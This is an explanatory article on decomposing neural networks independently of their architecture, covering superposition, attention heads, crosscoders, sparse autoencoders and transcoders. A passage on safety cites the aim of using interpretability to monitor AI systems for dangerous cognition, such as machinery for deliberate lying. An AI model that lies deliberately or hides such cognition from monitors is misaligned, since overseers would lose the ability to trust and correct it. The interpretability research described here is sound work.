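# Architecture-agnostic decomposition of neural networks

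## What does it mean to decompose a network independently of its architecture?

Architecture-agnostic decomposition is the attempt to split a trained neural network into parts that people can study separately, using a method that does not depend on how the network was designed. It is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If they choose the parts badly, the later steps can reveal little about the network. Most current tools for choosing parts suit one kind of network, usually the transformer, the design behind most language models.

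### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Most of them are arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input.

A typical layer takes a list of activations $x$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a fixed list $b$ (the bias), and applies a nonlinearity to each result. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the rows of $W$ are $(1, -2)$ and $(3, 1)$, the bias is zero and the input is $(2, 2)$. The multiplication gives $(-2, 8)$ and ReLU turns this into $(0, 8)$. Each number is the output of one neuron, and the first neuron is off on this input because its output is zero. A forward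 pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

Without the nonlinearity, depth would add nothing, because two matrices in a row, $W_2 W_1$, multiply out to a single matrix.

### Five model families

A model family is a set of networks that share an architecture. The simplest is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers like the one above, in which each neuron takes every number in the previous layer as input.

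A convolutional network processes images and other grids by sliding small blocks of weights, called filters, across them. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges in one corner of an image also responds to them everywhere else in it. Later layers apply more filters to the results.

Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the account of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At the end an unembedding matrix turns the sum into scores for the next token. Two sorts of layer alternate in between. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head moves information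 from one position to another:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head moves. The attention pattern $A$ determines where the head moves it from, and the head computes $A$ from the activations using two more matrices, the query and the key. The other kind of layer is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model with four layers, six heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and about 67 million weights. Excluding the embedding and unembedding, the model has 24 weight matrices, six per layer.

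A state space model handles sequences without attention. It carries a state $h$ of fixed size from one token to the next, and Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, give the basic recurrence as

$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

This $\bar{A}$ is unrelated to the attention pattern. Attention keeps the whole preceding text available, which takes more computation as the text grows, whereas a state space model has to compress the text into $h$. Gu and Dao made some of these quantities depend on the current token, so that the model can retain or discard information according to content. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes how the later Mamba-2 computes a decay factor between 0 and 1 from the input and multiplies the old state by it. The closer the factor is to 0, the less of the old state remains.

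A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer with many parallel versions of it, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token, so most of the weights go unused on any one token. A single model can also combine several architecture families. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model that combines Mamba layers, transformer layers and a mixture of experts, so a method tied to one family may not cover the whole model.

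All of these designs consist mostly of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinearities in between, and the multiplications account for nearly all of the arithmetic. They differ in how they use their matrices. A plain multilayer perceptron uses each weight once per forward pass. A convolutional network reuses its filters at every position in the image, and transformers and state space models reuse their weights at every token. In a state space model, the result of one step also feeds into the next, so the effect of a small change in a weight can accumulate over a long text. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, which no fixed matrix does, and a router makes an all-or-nothing choice about which parts of the network to use. A method meant to cover every family has to handle these differences, or at least not fail because of them.

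### Architectural units and learned mechanisms

Neurons, attention heads, layers and experts are architectural units, which a designer chose before training. A mechanism is a part of the algorithm that the network learned. Training does not force the two to coincide. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The network may use this fact as a single mechanism whenever it is relevant, yet store it across many neurons in several layers.

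There is fairly broad evidence that a network's architectural units often don't match its mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues review work showing that single neurons and attention heads can be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and that representations seem to extend over more than one layer. Whole layers also seem too coarse to serve as units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that individual parameters often fail to match a function, and treats how to divide a network as a core open problem. Designers could also try to make units and mechanisms match. In a mixture-of-experts model with enough experts, each active rarely enough, single experts might become interpretable. However, Sharkey and colleagues note that many attempts to train interpretable activations directly have reduced performance without fully removing polysemanticity.

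It is not fully settled whether large networks contain well-defined mechanisms, though the word "mechanism" suggests that they do. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms, or does not use them all equally, on every input. A network that used them all equally on every input would have no separable parts to find. The paper adds in a footnote that a reader must first accept, on philosophical grounds, that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

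### Superposition

One reason why neurons make poor units is superposition, the representation of more variables than a layer has dimensions, by directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network small enough to draw. The network takes five input variables, or features, squeezes them into two dimensions and tries to restore all five:

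$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, one column per feature, and each column is an arrow in a plane. When most features are active most of the time, the trained network represents the two most important features as arrows at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and the arrows form a pentagon.

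The pentagon example shows how superposition causes interference. Five arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart, represent the five features. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the hidden vector's readings along the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first is signal, and the rest are interference. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias removes the two at 0.31 but also weakens the true reading a little. If features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, the readings become 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the largest belongs to feature 2, which is off. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

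Two dimensions are an extreme case. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a wide layer can hold many features with only mild interference. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if a trained toy model uses its full capacity, its features must divide into separate subspaces and spread evenly within each one.

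### Rank, and why ordinary matrix algebra falls short

A rank-one matrix is what results from multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0 & 1\\6 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 5, 2)$, the dot product with the row is $3 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot 2 = 5$, so the output is five times the column, $(5, 10)$. Every input yields a multiple of $(1, 2)$. A rank-one matrix thus measures how far the input points in one direction and returns that amount along another. This is about the simplest operation a weight matrix can contain.

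Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed. The rank is at most the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns, so the pentagon matrix has rank 2. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, makes the pieces perpendicular to one another and orders them by a strength called the singular value. It splits the pentagon matrix into two pieces.

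Braun and colleagues argue that the network has five mechanisms, one for each feature. The matrix for each feature keeps that feature's column of $W$ and has zeros everywhere else. These five matrices each have rank one and sum exactly to $W$. When only one feature is active, its matrix can replace $W$ with almost no change in the output, because ReLU removes the interference. SVD cannot find these five matrices because it gives only as many components as the rank of $W$, which is less than five.

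Allowing more pieces than the rank removes that limit and creates a new difficulty, because the number of ways to write a matrix as a sum is infinite. Even the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, splits equally well into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

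Algebra alone gives no reason to prefer one split. The reason has to come from how the network behaves.

### Ablation and toy models

Ablation supplies that kind of evidence. A researcher switches a part off, or turns it down by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, and checks whether the output changes. In the pentagon network with only feature 1 active, removing the pieces for features 2 to 5 barely changes the output, while removing the piece for feature 1 destroys it. This result holds only for that input, since a part can be unnecessary on one sentence and essential on the next. Bushnaq and colleagues give two ordinary reasons why a part may be unnecessary on a given input. The activations may have no component in the direction the weights respond to, or a later neuron may be off. Parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, uses such ablations to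 choose among the possible sums.

Toy models like the pentagon network are useful for testing decomposition methods because the researcher built the task, can inspect every weight and has a good idea of what the parts ought to be. In a large language model nobody knows the right decomposition, so it is hard to tell whether a plausible-looking result is correct. If a method misses the five columns of a $2 \times 5$ matrix, there is little reason to trust it on 67 million weights. Success on a toy model is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a large one. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and Braun and colleagues call even the five column matrices only "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth.

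### Applicability, invariance and comparability

"Architecture-agnostic" can express at least three different requirements. The literature has no settled names for them, so the ones below are working labels.

Applicability means that a method runs on any model family without redesign. Braun and colleagues claim this for parameter decomposition. The weights of any network can be written as one long list of numbers, and this list can be split without specifying which entries belong to an attention head and which to a convolutional filter. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise say that such methods apply readily to any architecture. By contrast, one weakness of sparse dictionary learning (the group of methods that includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders), according to Sharkey and colleagues, is that it does not transfer straightforwardly to every architecture.

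Invariance asks for more. An invariant method gives the same answer for the same algorithm, however the weights happen to implement it. SVD, run on each weight matrix in turn, could meet the requirement of applicability and would fail this one. It works on any matrix, so it works on every family in this section. But consider two tiny networks, each with two matrices in a row and no nonlinearity between them:

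| | First matrix | Second matrix | Product | Singular values of the first matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 |
| Network B | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.62 and 0.62 |

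Both networks return every input unchanged. Network B merely stores its intermediate result in different coordinates, which the second matrix then undoes. SVD nevertheless finds two equally strong parts in A, and a strong and a weak one in B. The example is a small case of a general point in *Toy Models of Superposition*: apply some invertible transformation $M$ to a word embedding and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, and the model stays identical while its coordinates become totally different. Real transformers have this freedom in the residual stream, which one can rotate, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing what the model does. (A pure rotation would leave the singular values alone. The transformation in network B also stretches.)

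Layers pose a harder version of the problem. Braun and colleagues built two toy networks to compute the same 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. One has all 50 neurons in a single layer, and the other has 25 in each of two layers. An invariant method would describe a given function the same way whether the network computes it in one layer or across two. Braun and colleagues want a formalism that is completely unaffected by such rearrangements, but concede that theirs is not there yet. It measures complexity by the rank of matrices, which is meaningful only relative to the layers those matrices belong to.

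Invariance also depends on what counts as the same algorithm, and producing the same outputs is not enough. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, whereas a person would add and carry. Another network might produce the same sums from a memorized table. A good method should distinguish these algorithms while treating networks A and B alike, but researchers have not agreed on a rule for which differences should count in a large model.

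Comparability requires that a method's results for different architectures can be compared, so that a researcher can ask whether a convolutional network and a transformer, for example, learned the same mechanism. A method might run on both but return parts that share no common measure. A similar problem arises even within a single network. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with those of transcoders in one small transformer, they found no straightforward way to count "active parts" for both, and reported three different counts. Comparing across architectures is harder because two networks trained on the same data will seldom learn exactly the same algorithm, so the comparison needs a measure of partial similarity as well as a test for identity. Braun and colleagues name a search for structures common to convolutional networks, transformers and state space models as a promising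 use of their method, but they experimented only on small toy networks.

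## Why do researchers want a method that does not depend on the architecture?

The best-documented reason is that the mechanisms a network learns often don't correspond to the parts its designer chose. Most of the evidence comes from attention heads and layers in transformers. Researchers also want to avoid rebuilding their tools for each new design, to compare what different model families learn, and to keep safety methods working when architectures change.

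### Computations shared between attention heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan set out to produce sharing between attention heads in a toy model. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". For example, if a 0 came earlier, 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. A single head cannot learn both patterns without errors, because it copies the same information from the 0 whether the current token is 1 or 2. When the data contained more conflicting patterns than the model had heads, the model encoded each pattern across at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition.

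Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. Head 0 always looks at the current token and raises the score of the token that would complete the pattern. Head 1 looks for an earlier 0. If there is one, head 1 adds nothing. If there isn't, it looks at the current token and cancels head 0. When the current token is 1, the effect on the score for 4 is:

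| Earlier text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| contains no 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Together the heads compute an if-statement, and two heads can handle many such patterns with zero loss. Trained models are messier, with the two heads dividing the patterns between them. The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that superposition is the right description. A reader's comment on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* makes the more general point that an algorithm can span several heads without the model containing more circuits than the heads can hold. The name matters little for choosing how to divide the model into parts, because anyone who inspected only head 0 would wrongly conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1.

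Other toy models come closer to superposition in the original sense. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), took five attention behaviours and had a model learn how to mix them into two heads. The model arranged the five in a geometry much like that of features in superposition, but only when the weights that determine what each head moves were sparse. The model was given its attention patterns, so the experiment shows that such packing is possible but leaves open whether ordinary training produces it. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives an example with trained attention heads, in a model that solves several regression tasks from examples in its input. When the model has two heads per task, each task gets its own pair, but when it has three heads for two tasks, all three contribute to both. Whether a head matches a mechanism may therefore depend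 on how many heads the designer provided.

Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that many heads often seem to do the same job on some kinds of text, and raises the question of whether heads are the right unit to study. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an example using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature was active inside questions beginning with "Which", and three heads in the same layer each accounted for more than 10 per cent of its variance.

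In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea across a whole layer of an 18-layer transformer. Their multi-token transcoder learns features that move information between tokens, and each feature can use a weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. A version that tied each feature to a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The team considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

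*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attention layers of two language models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, with Lorsa, a set of thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. About 25 per cent of the Lorsa heads are spread across several of the original heads. One of these predicts "you" by finding an earlier place in the text where "you" followed the current word, and it draws almost equally on two original heads in one layer.

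These results are not proof, partly because the learned units may not be ones the model itself uses. In May 2026, Luger, Kamath and colleagues wrote in *HeadVis* that they suspected some attention behaviours were spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The "you" unit probably wouldn't qualify, because each of its two heads is recognisable on its own as doing this kind of copying.

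The same team has clearer evidence that one head can do several jobs. A head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier work had linked to measuring line width, attends from each newline to a previous one. It also connects the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. The head's internal activations form separate clusters for the three behaviours. A head can do several jobs without superposition because, unlike a neuron, which writes in only one direction, it can write unrelated results in different directions that later layers can distinguish. So a head can be too large a unit even if no mechanism spans more than one head.

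### Representations spread over layers

Layers present a similar problem, because a feature can form over several of them. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to the activations of all layers of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to follow individual entries through the network. One entry represented "left" as a verb. It was equally active for every sense of the word at layer 0 and favoured the verb by layer 2. At layer 4, a classifier using only this entry's activation separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5, against 96.3 for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another entry, for runs of adjectives, began to appear at layer 4 but became reliable only at layer 8.

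That dictionary treats a feature as the same in two layers only if it points in the same direction in both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, dropped this condition. A crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths $f$ from the activations $a^l$ of all layers $l$, and then reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder:

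$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l(x) = W^l_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b^l_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

A crosscoder feature counts as the same feature in every layer because it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes between layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had substantially lower loss. Most features peaked in one layer, but many faded gradually and remained strong across most of the network. Their directions also changed between layers, so the residual stream was not just carrying a fixed vector forward.

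It is much harder to show that several layers compute a feature together. Lindsey and colleagues note that the result would look much the same if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that layers form jointly, and finds no published bound on how many features a group of layers could hold jointly. Jermyn and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they trained one autoencoder on the value vectors (the information that attention heads move) of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They took this as significant evidence of cross-layer representations, but some of the saving could come from information that persists from layer 4 to layer 10.

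Training choices also affect whether a crosscoder finds features that span layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) points out that nothing in a crosscoder's usual objective stops a feature from depending on a single layer. It proposes hiding random layers from the encoder while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them, which penalizes single-layer features. This should help researchers find features that span layers, but the number they find will then depend partly on how often they hide a layer.

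### The cost of rebuilding tools

If mechanisms don't match architectural units, researchers need a better way to divide networks into parts, but they don't necessarily need one method for every architecture. For example, He and colleagues used a tool made only for attention to find parts that cross heads. The case for a general method depends on how much work it takes to keep building such specialized tools. Braun and colleagues argue that it is unclear how to adapt dictionary learning to mechanisms that cross heads or layers, and that a general approach needing no adaptation would be preferable.

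Even within a single model family, researchers can spend years trying to extend a method from one kind of layer to another, as they have with MLP and attention layers. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers were already getting interpretable features by training small networks to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They were also starting to try the same with attention, using a wide attention layer with many simple heads. Jermyn and colleagues later reported that this version had produced some interpretable heads, but that they could not resolve difficulties in training it. The team went on to try multi-token transcoders, autoencoders on the value vectors, autoencoders on the attention outputs, and a separate method for explaining why a head attends where it does. More than two years after the first attempts, Luger and colleagues wrote that researchers still did not know how to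 do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs.

A hybrid model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano makes the problem worse because it has more kinds of layer. A multi-token transcoder builds its features from the attention patterns of existing heads, but a Mamba layer does not compute such patterns explicitly, so a researcher would have to choose a substitute. In an expert layer, a researcher has to choose between one dictionary per expert and one for the whole layer, and decide how to treat the router. A plain sparse autoencoder avoids most of these decisions because it can run on any vector of activations. However, Sharkey and colleagues object that it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs without explaining the mechanism itself.

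Each new tool also needs training. Lorsa uses 18 million parameters for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, where the original layer has 2.25 million, and 512 million for each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the original has 64 million. A general method would save design work, and what researchers learn about which settings work might carry over from one model family to the next, though the method would not necessarily take less compute to run.

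### Comparing families, and safety

A common method would also let researchers test whether different families learn the same mechanisms. Several studies already compare families, but if each family needs its own tool, a difference in the results may come from the tools instead of the networks. The comparison also needs a criterion for what counts as "the same". A direction in one network's activations has no natural counterpart in a network with different dimensions, so Yun and colleagues' criterion cannot be applied across families as it stands. The crosscoder's criterion is being active on the same inputs, and it can be applied across families because two networks can receive the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues tried crosscoders on pairs of models and found some signs that the approach worked, but also many features that they did not understand. Even when two features are active on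 the same inputs, this is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, the Fourier and lookup-table versions of addition could both have a feature that is active whenever the sum is 7.

Safety researchers have a more practical reason to want generality. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, edit their internal mechanisms, and predict how they will act in new situations. They also list work on a broader range of model families as an open problem. Anthropic's July 2023 update lists specific targets, such as machinery for deliberate lying, planning over many steps, and representations of the model's own training. None of these targets is defined in terms of an architecture. But if a monitor looks for them in particular attention heads, a developer who replaces some of the attention layers with Mamba layers would have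 to rebuild it.

Poorly chosen parts do the most obvious harm when researchers edit a network. A researcher who switched off the head that Luger and colleagues examined, hoping to change how a model handles line breaks, could also change how it handles years and long words. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that activation-based methods also make precise edits difficult, because they describe a network with functions of a different form from its own, and a change to those functions does not translate directly into a change to the weights. This is mainly an argument for working with weights, but it also supports a general method, since every family of architectures has weights.

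Even with a general method for splitting networks, researchers would still have to explain the parts of each new model and test those explanations. Results also depend on the data, even within one architecture. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted data had them.

### The case for using the architecture

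The main argument against generality is that it ignores exact information about how a network computes, which researchers already have from the architecture. For example, they know which matrices in an attention head determine where it attends and which determine what it moves. Luger and colleagues used this knowledge to study another head in Claude Haiku 3.5. They wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities belong to one country, when one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This happens because of how the query and key matrices transform the residual stream. There, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the two matrices are applied, the average is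 −0.47. A method that treated all the weights as one unlabelled list would have to rediscover what these matrices do.

Supporters of parameter decomposition can reply that their approach need not discard this information. Their methods test each part by running the actual network, including its attention and nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues also use the query, key, value and output matrices to interpret their parts, which often span several heads. The architecture helps them explain a part but does not determine where the part ends. This answers the objection fairly well but makes the approach somewhat less general, because the analysis of queries and keys would need a replacement in a Mamba layer.

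Luger and colleagues have a related worry about faithfulness. A transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer it replaces, which gives some reason to think it computes its result in the same way, though they admit this assumption sometimes fails. They are warier of attention units that look nothing like attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a description should keep the network's own form, so they divide the original weights into parts.

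Another objection is that most language models are transformers, so good transformer tools would cover most of what matters. Hybrid models weaken this argument. So does the long struggle to interpret attention, because transformers already contain two kinds of layer that need different tools. Still, someone who expects transformers to remain dominant has little reason to accept a worse tool today to cover models that few people use.

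It is unclear whether a general tool would be worse than a specialised one. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder is general in the limited sense that it doesn't assign features to layers in advance. At large budgets, it took about twice as much training compute as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. They also tried restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but no window size gave an especially good balance of compute and performance. But Jermyn and colleagues got worse results when they tied features to single heads. Lorsa, an attention-specific method from He and colleagues, was about as interpretable as ordinary autoencoders of the same size. In 24 comparisons using automated interpretability scores, its units scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and the same in 15. Its advantage was that it could also help explain how several heads produce a feature together.

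None of these tools is fully architecture-agnostic, so they give only indirect evidence about a method that is. Braun and colleagues' first version of parameter decomposition was a more direct test, but they judged it suitable only for toy models because it took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings.

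## Which architectural assumptions do current methods make?

Every current method for decomposing a neural network relies on some assumption about how the network's layers compute. For example, a method may assume that a layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, or that it processes each token independently of the others. Each method is therefore limited to networks where its assumption holds.

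### Neurons

Neuron-level analysis treats each neuron as a part and studies which inputs activate it and what it adds to the output. This makes sense because the nonlinearity acts on one number at a time. Suppose a layer's two neurons receive $(1, -1)$. ReLU turns this into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so the neurons' own axes matter in a way that other axes don't.

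Individual coordinates mean little where no nonlinearity acts on them separately, as in the residual stream or the state $h$ of a simple state space model that multiplies the whole state by one decay factor. Rotating $h$ in such a model, along with $\bar{B}$ and $C$, leaves the output unchanged.

Even where the axes do matter, superposition can make single neurons poor parts. How poor depends partly on how strongly they are active. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied the gated MLPs of recent language models, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

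$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so for large positive $g_i$ the activation is close to $g_i u_i$, which equals $\tfrac14(u_i+g_i)^2 - \tfrac14(u_i-g_i)^2$. Large positive activations therefore come from the direction $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$, and large negative ones from $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. At their highest activations, these features were about as easy to interpret as features from a learned dictionary. The neuron features did noticeably worse when the test also included weaker activations.

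Neurons also rarely matched narrow concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best learned feature was active on the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron was active in almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such models can represent finer concepts because they have many more neurons. If so, neurons may be better units in some model families than in others, even with similar nonlinearities.

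### Attention heads

Head-level analysis treats each attention head as a part and describes it with two matrix products. The first determines where the head looks. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current token and $x_j$ the one at an earlier token, the attention score between them is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices and $d$ is the length of a query. A softmax then turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are row $i$ of the attention pattern $A$. The second product, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it looks at a token. Researchers call the two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit, after the framework that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021.

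Working with products of weight matrices removes an arbitrary choice. For any invertible $M$, replacing $W_V$ by $M W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ changes neither their product nor what the model computes. The analysis is therefore invariant to this change, but only within a single head. Many recent transformers rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the QK product is different for each distance between tokens.

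*Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* describes a simple test for copying. Multiplying the OV product by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a token-by-token table. Large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict the same token. The test uses only weights, so it needs no data.

These methods assume that the network has heads, that each head computes its pattern from pairs of tokens, and that the head is a sensible unit. The last assumption is doubtful even in transformers, because some heads share one computation or do several unrelated jobs. He et al. cite an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 that failed for more than 90 per cent of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides heads further, splitting the space in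 which queries and keys interact into a few low-rank parts that people can interpret, such as parts for categories of meaning. The method relaxes the assumption that a head does one thing, but it still needs queries and keys.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the network's own units. In the standard version, which *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder tries to restore $x$ from them:

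$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, so that few are active at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

The pentagon network shows what the second term does. Suppose the dictionary contains the five arrows and the hidden vector is arrow 1 at strength 1. The autoencoder can restore this vector exactly with feature 1 alone, which gives a penalty of $\lambda$. It can also restore it exactly with the two neighbouring arrows, but each would need a strength of 1.62, which gives a penalty of $3.24\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the feature that was really on.

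A researcher using an autoencoder has to choose a site, such as the residual stream after layer 10, and the features describe only what is present there. The method also processes each token's vector separately and assumes that the network represents variables as directions. A network might instead store the day of the week as a point on a circle. An autoencoder would then probably return several features for different stretches of the circle, and its output would not show that they belong together.

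An autoencoder can still be run on other architectures, using inputs such as the vector of filter outputs at each position in an image or a Mamba layer's output for each token. The method gives an answer even when its assumptions are wrong, but that answer may be poor.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it has to imitate a computation. The loss in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is

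$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ its list of feature strengths. The dictionaries can be large: those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

Each feature reads along one direction, its encoder vector, and writes along another, its decoder vector. This makes it easy to calculate how one feature affects another. Ignoring normalisation, if a feature in layer 3 has strength 2 and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the encoder vector of a feature in layer 5, it contributes 0.6 to the later feature through the residual stream. If the original neurons were between them, the effect would depend on a nonlinearity and on everything else that was active.

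Transcoders assume that a layer's output at each token depends only on its input at that token. MLP layers satisfy this exactly, but attention layers do not. In the earlier toy model, when the current token is 1, two heads together raise the score for 4 by 1 if a 0 came before and leave it unchanged otherwise. The layer's input at the current token is the same in both cases. A transcoder receives only that input, so it must produce the same output for both, and if they are equally common its best prediction is 0.5. More features or training data would not help, because the missing information is at another position.

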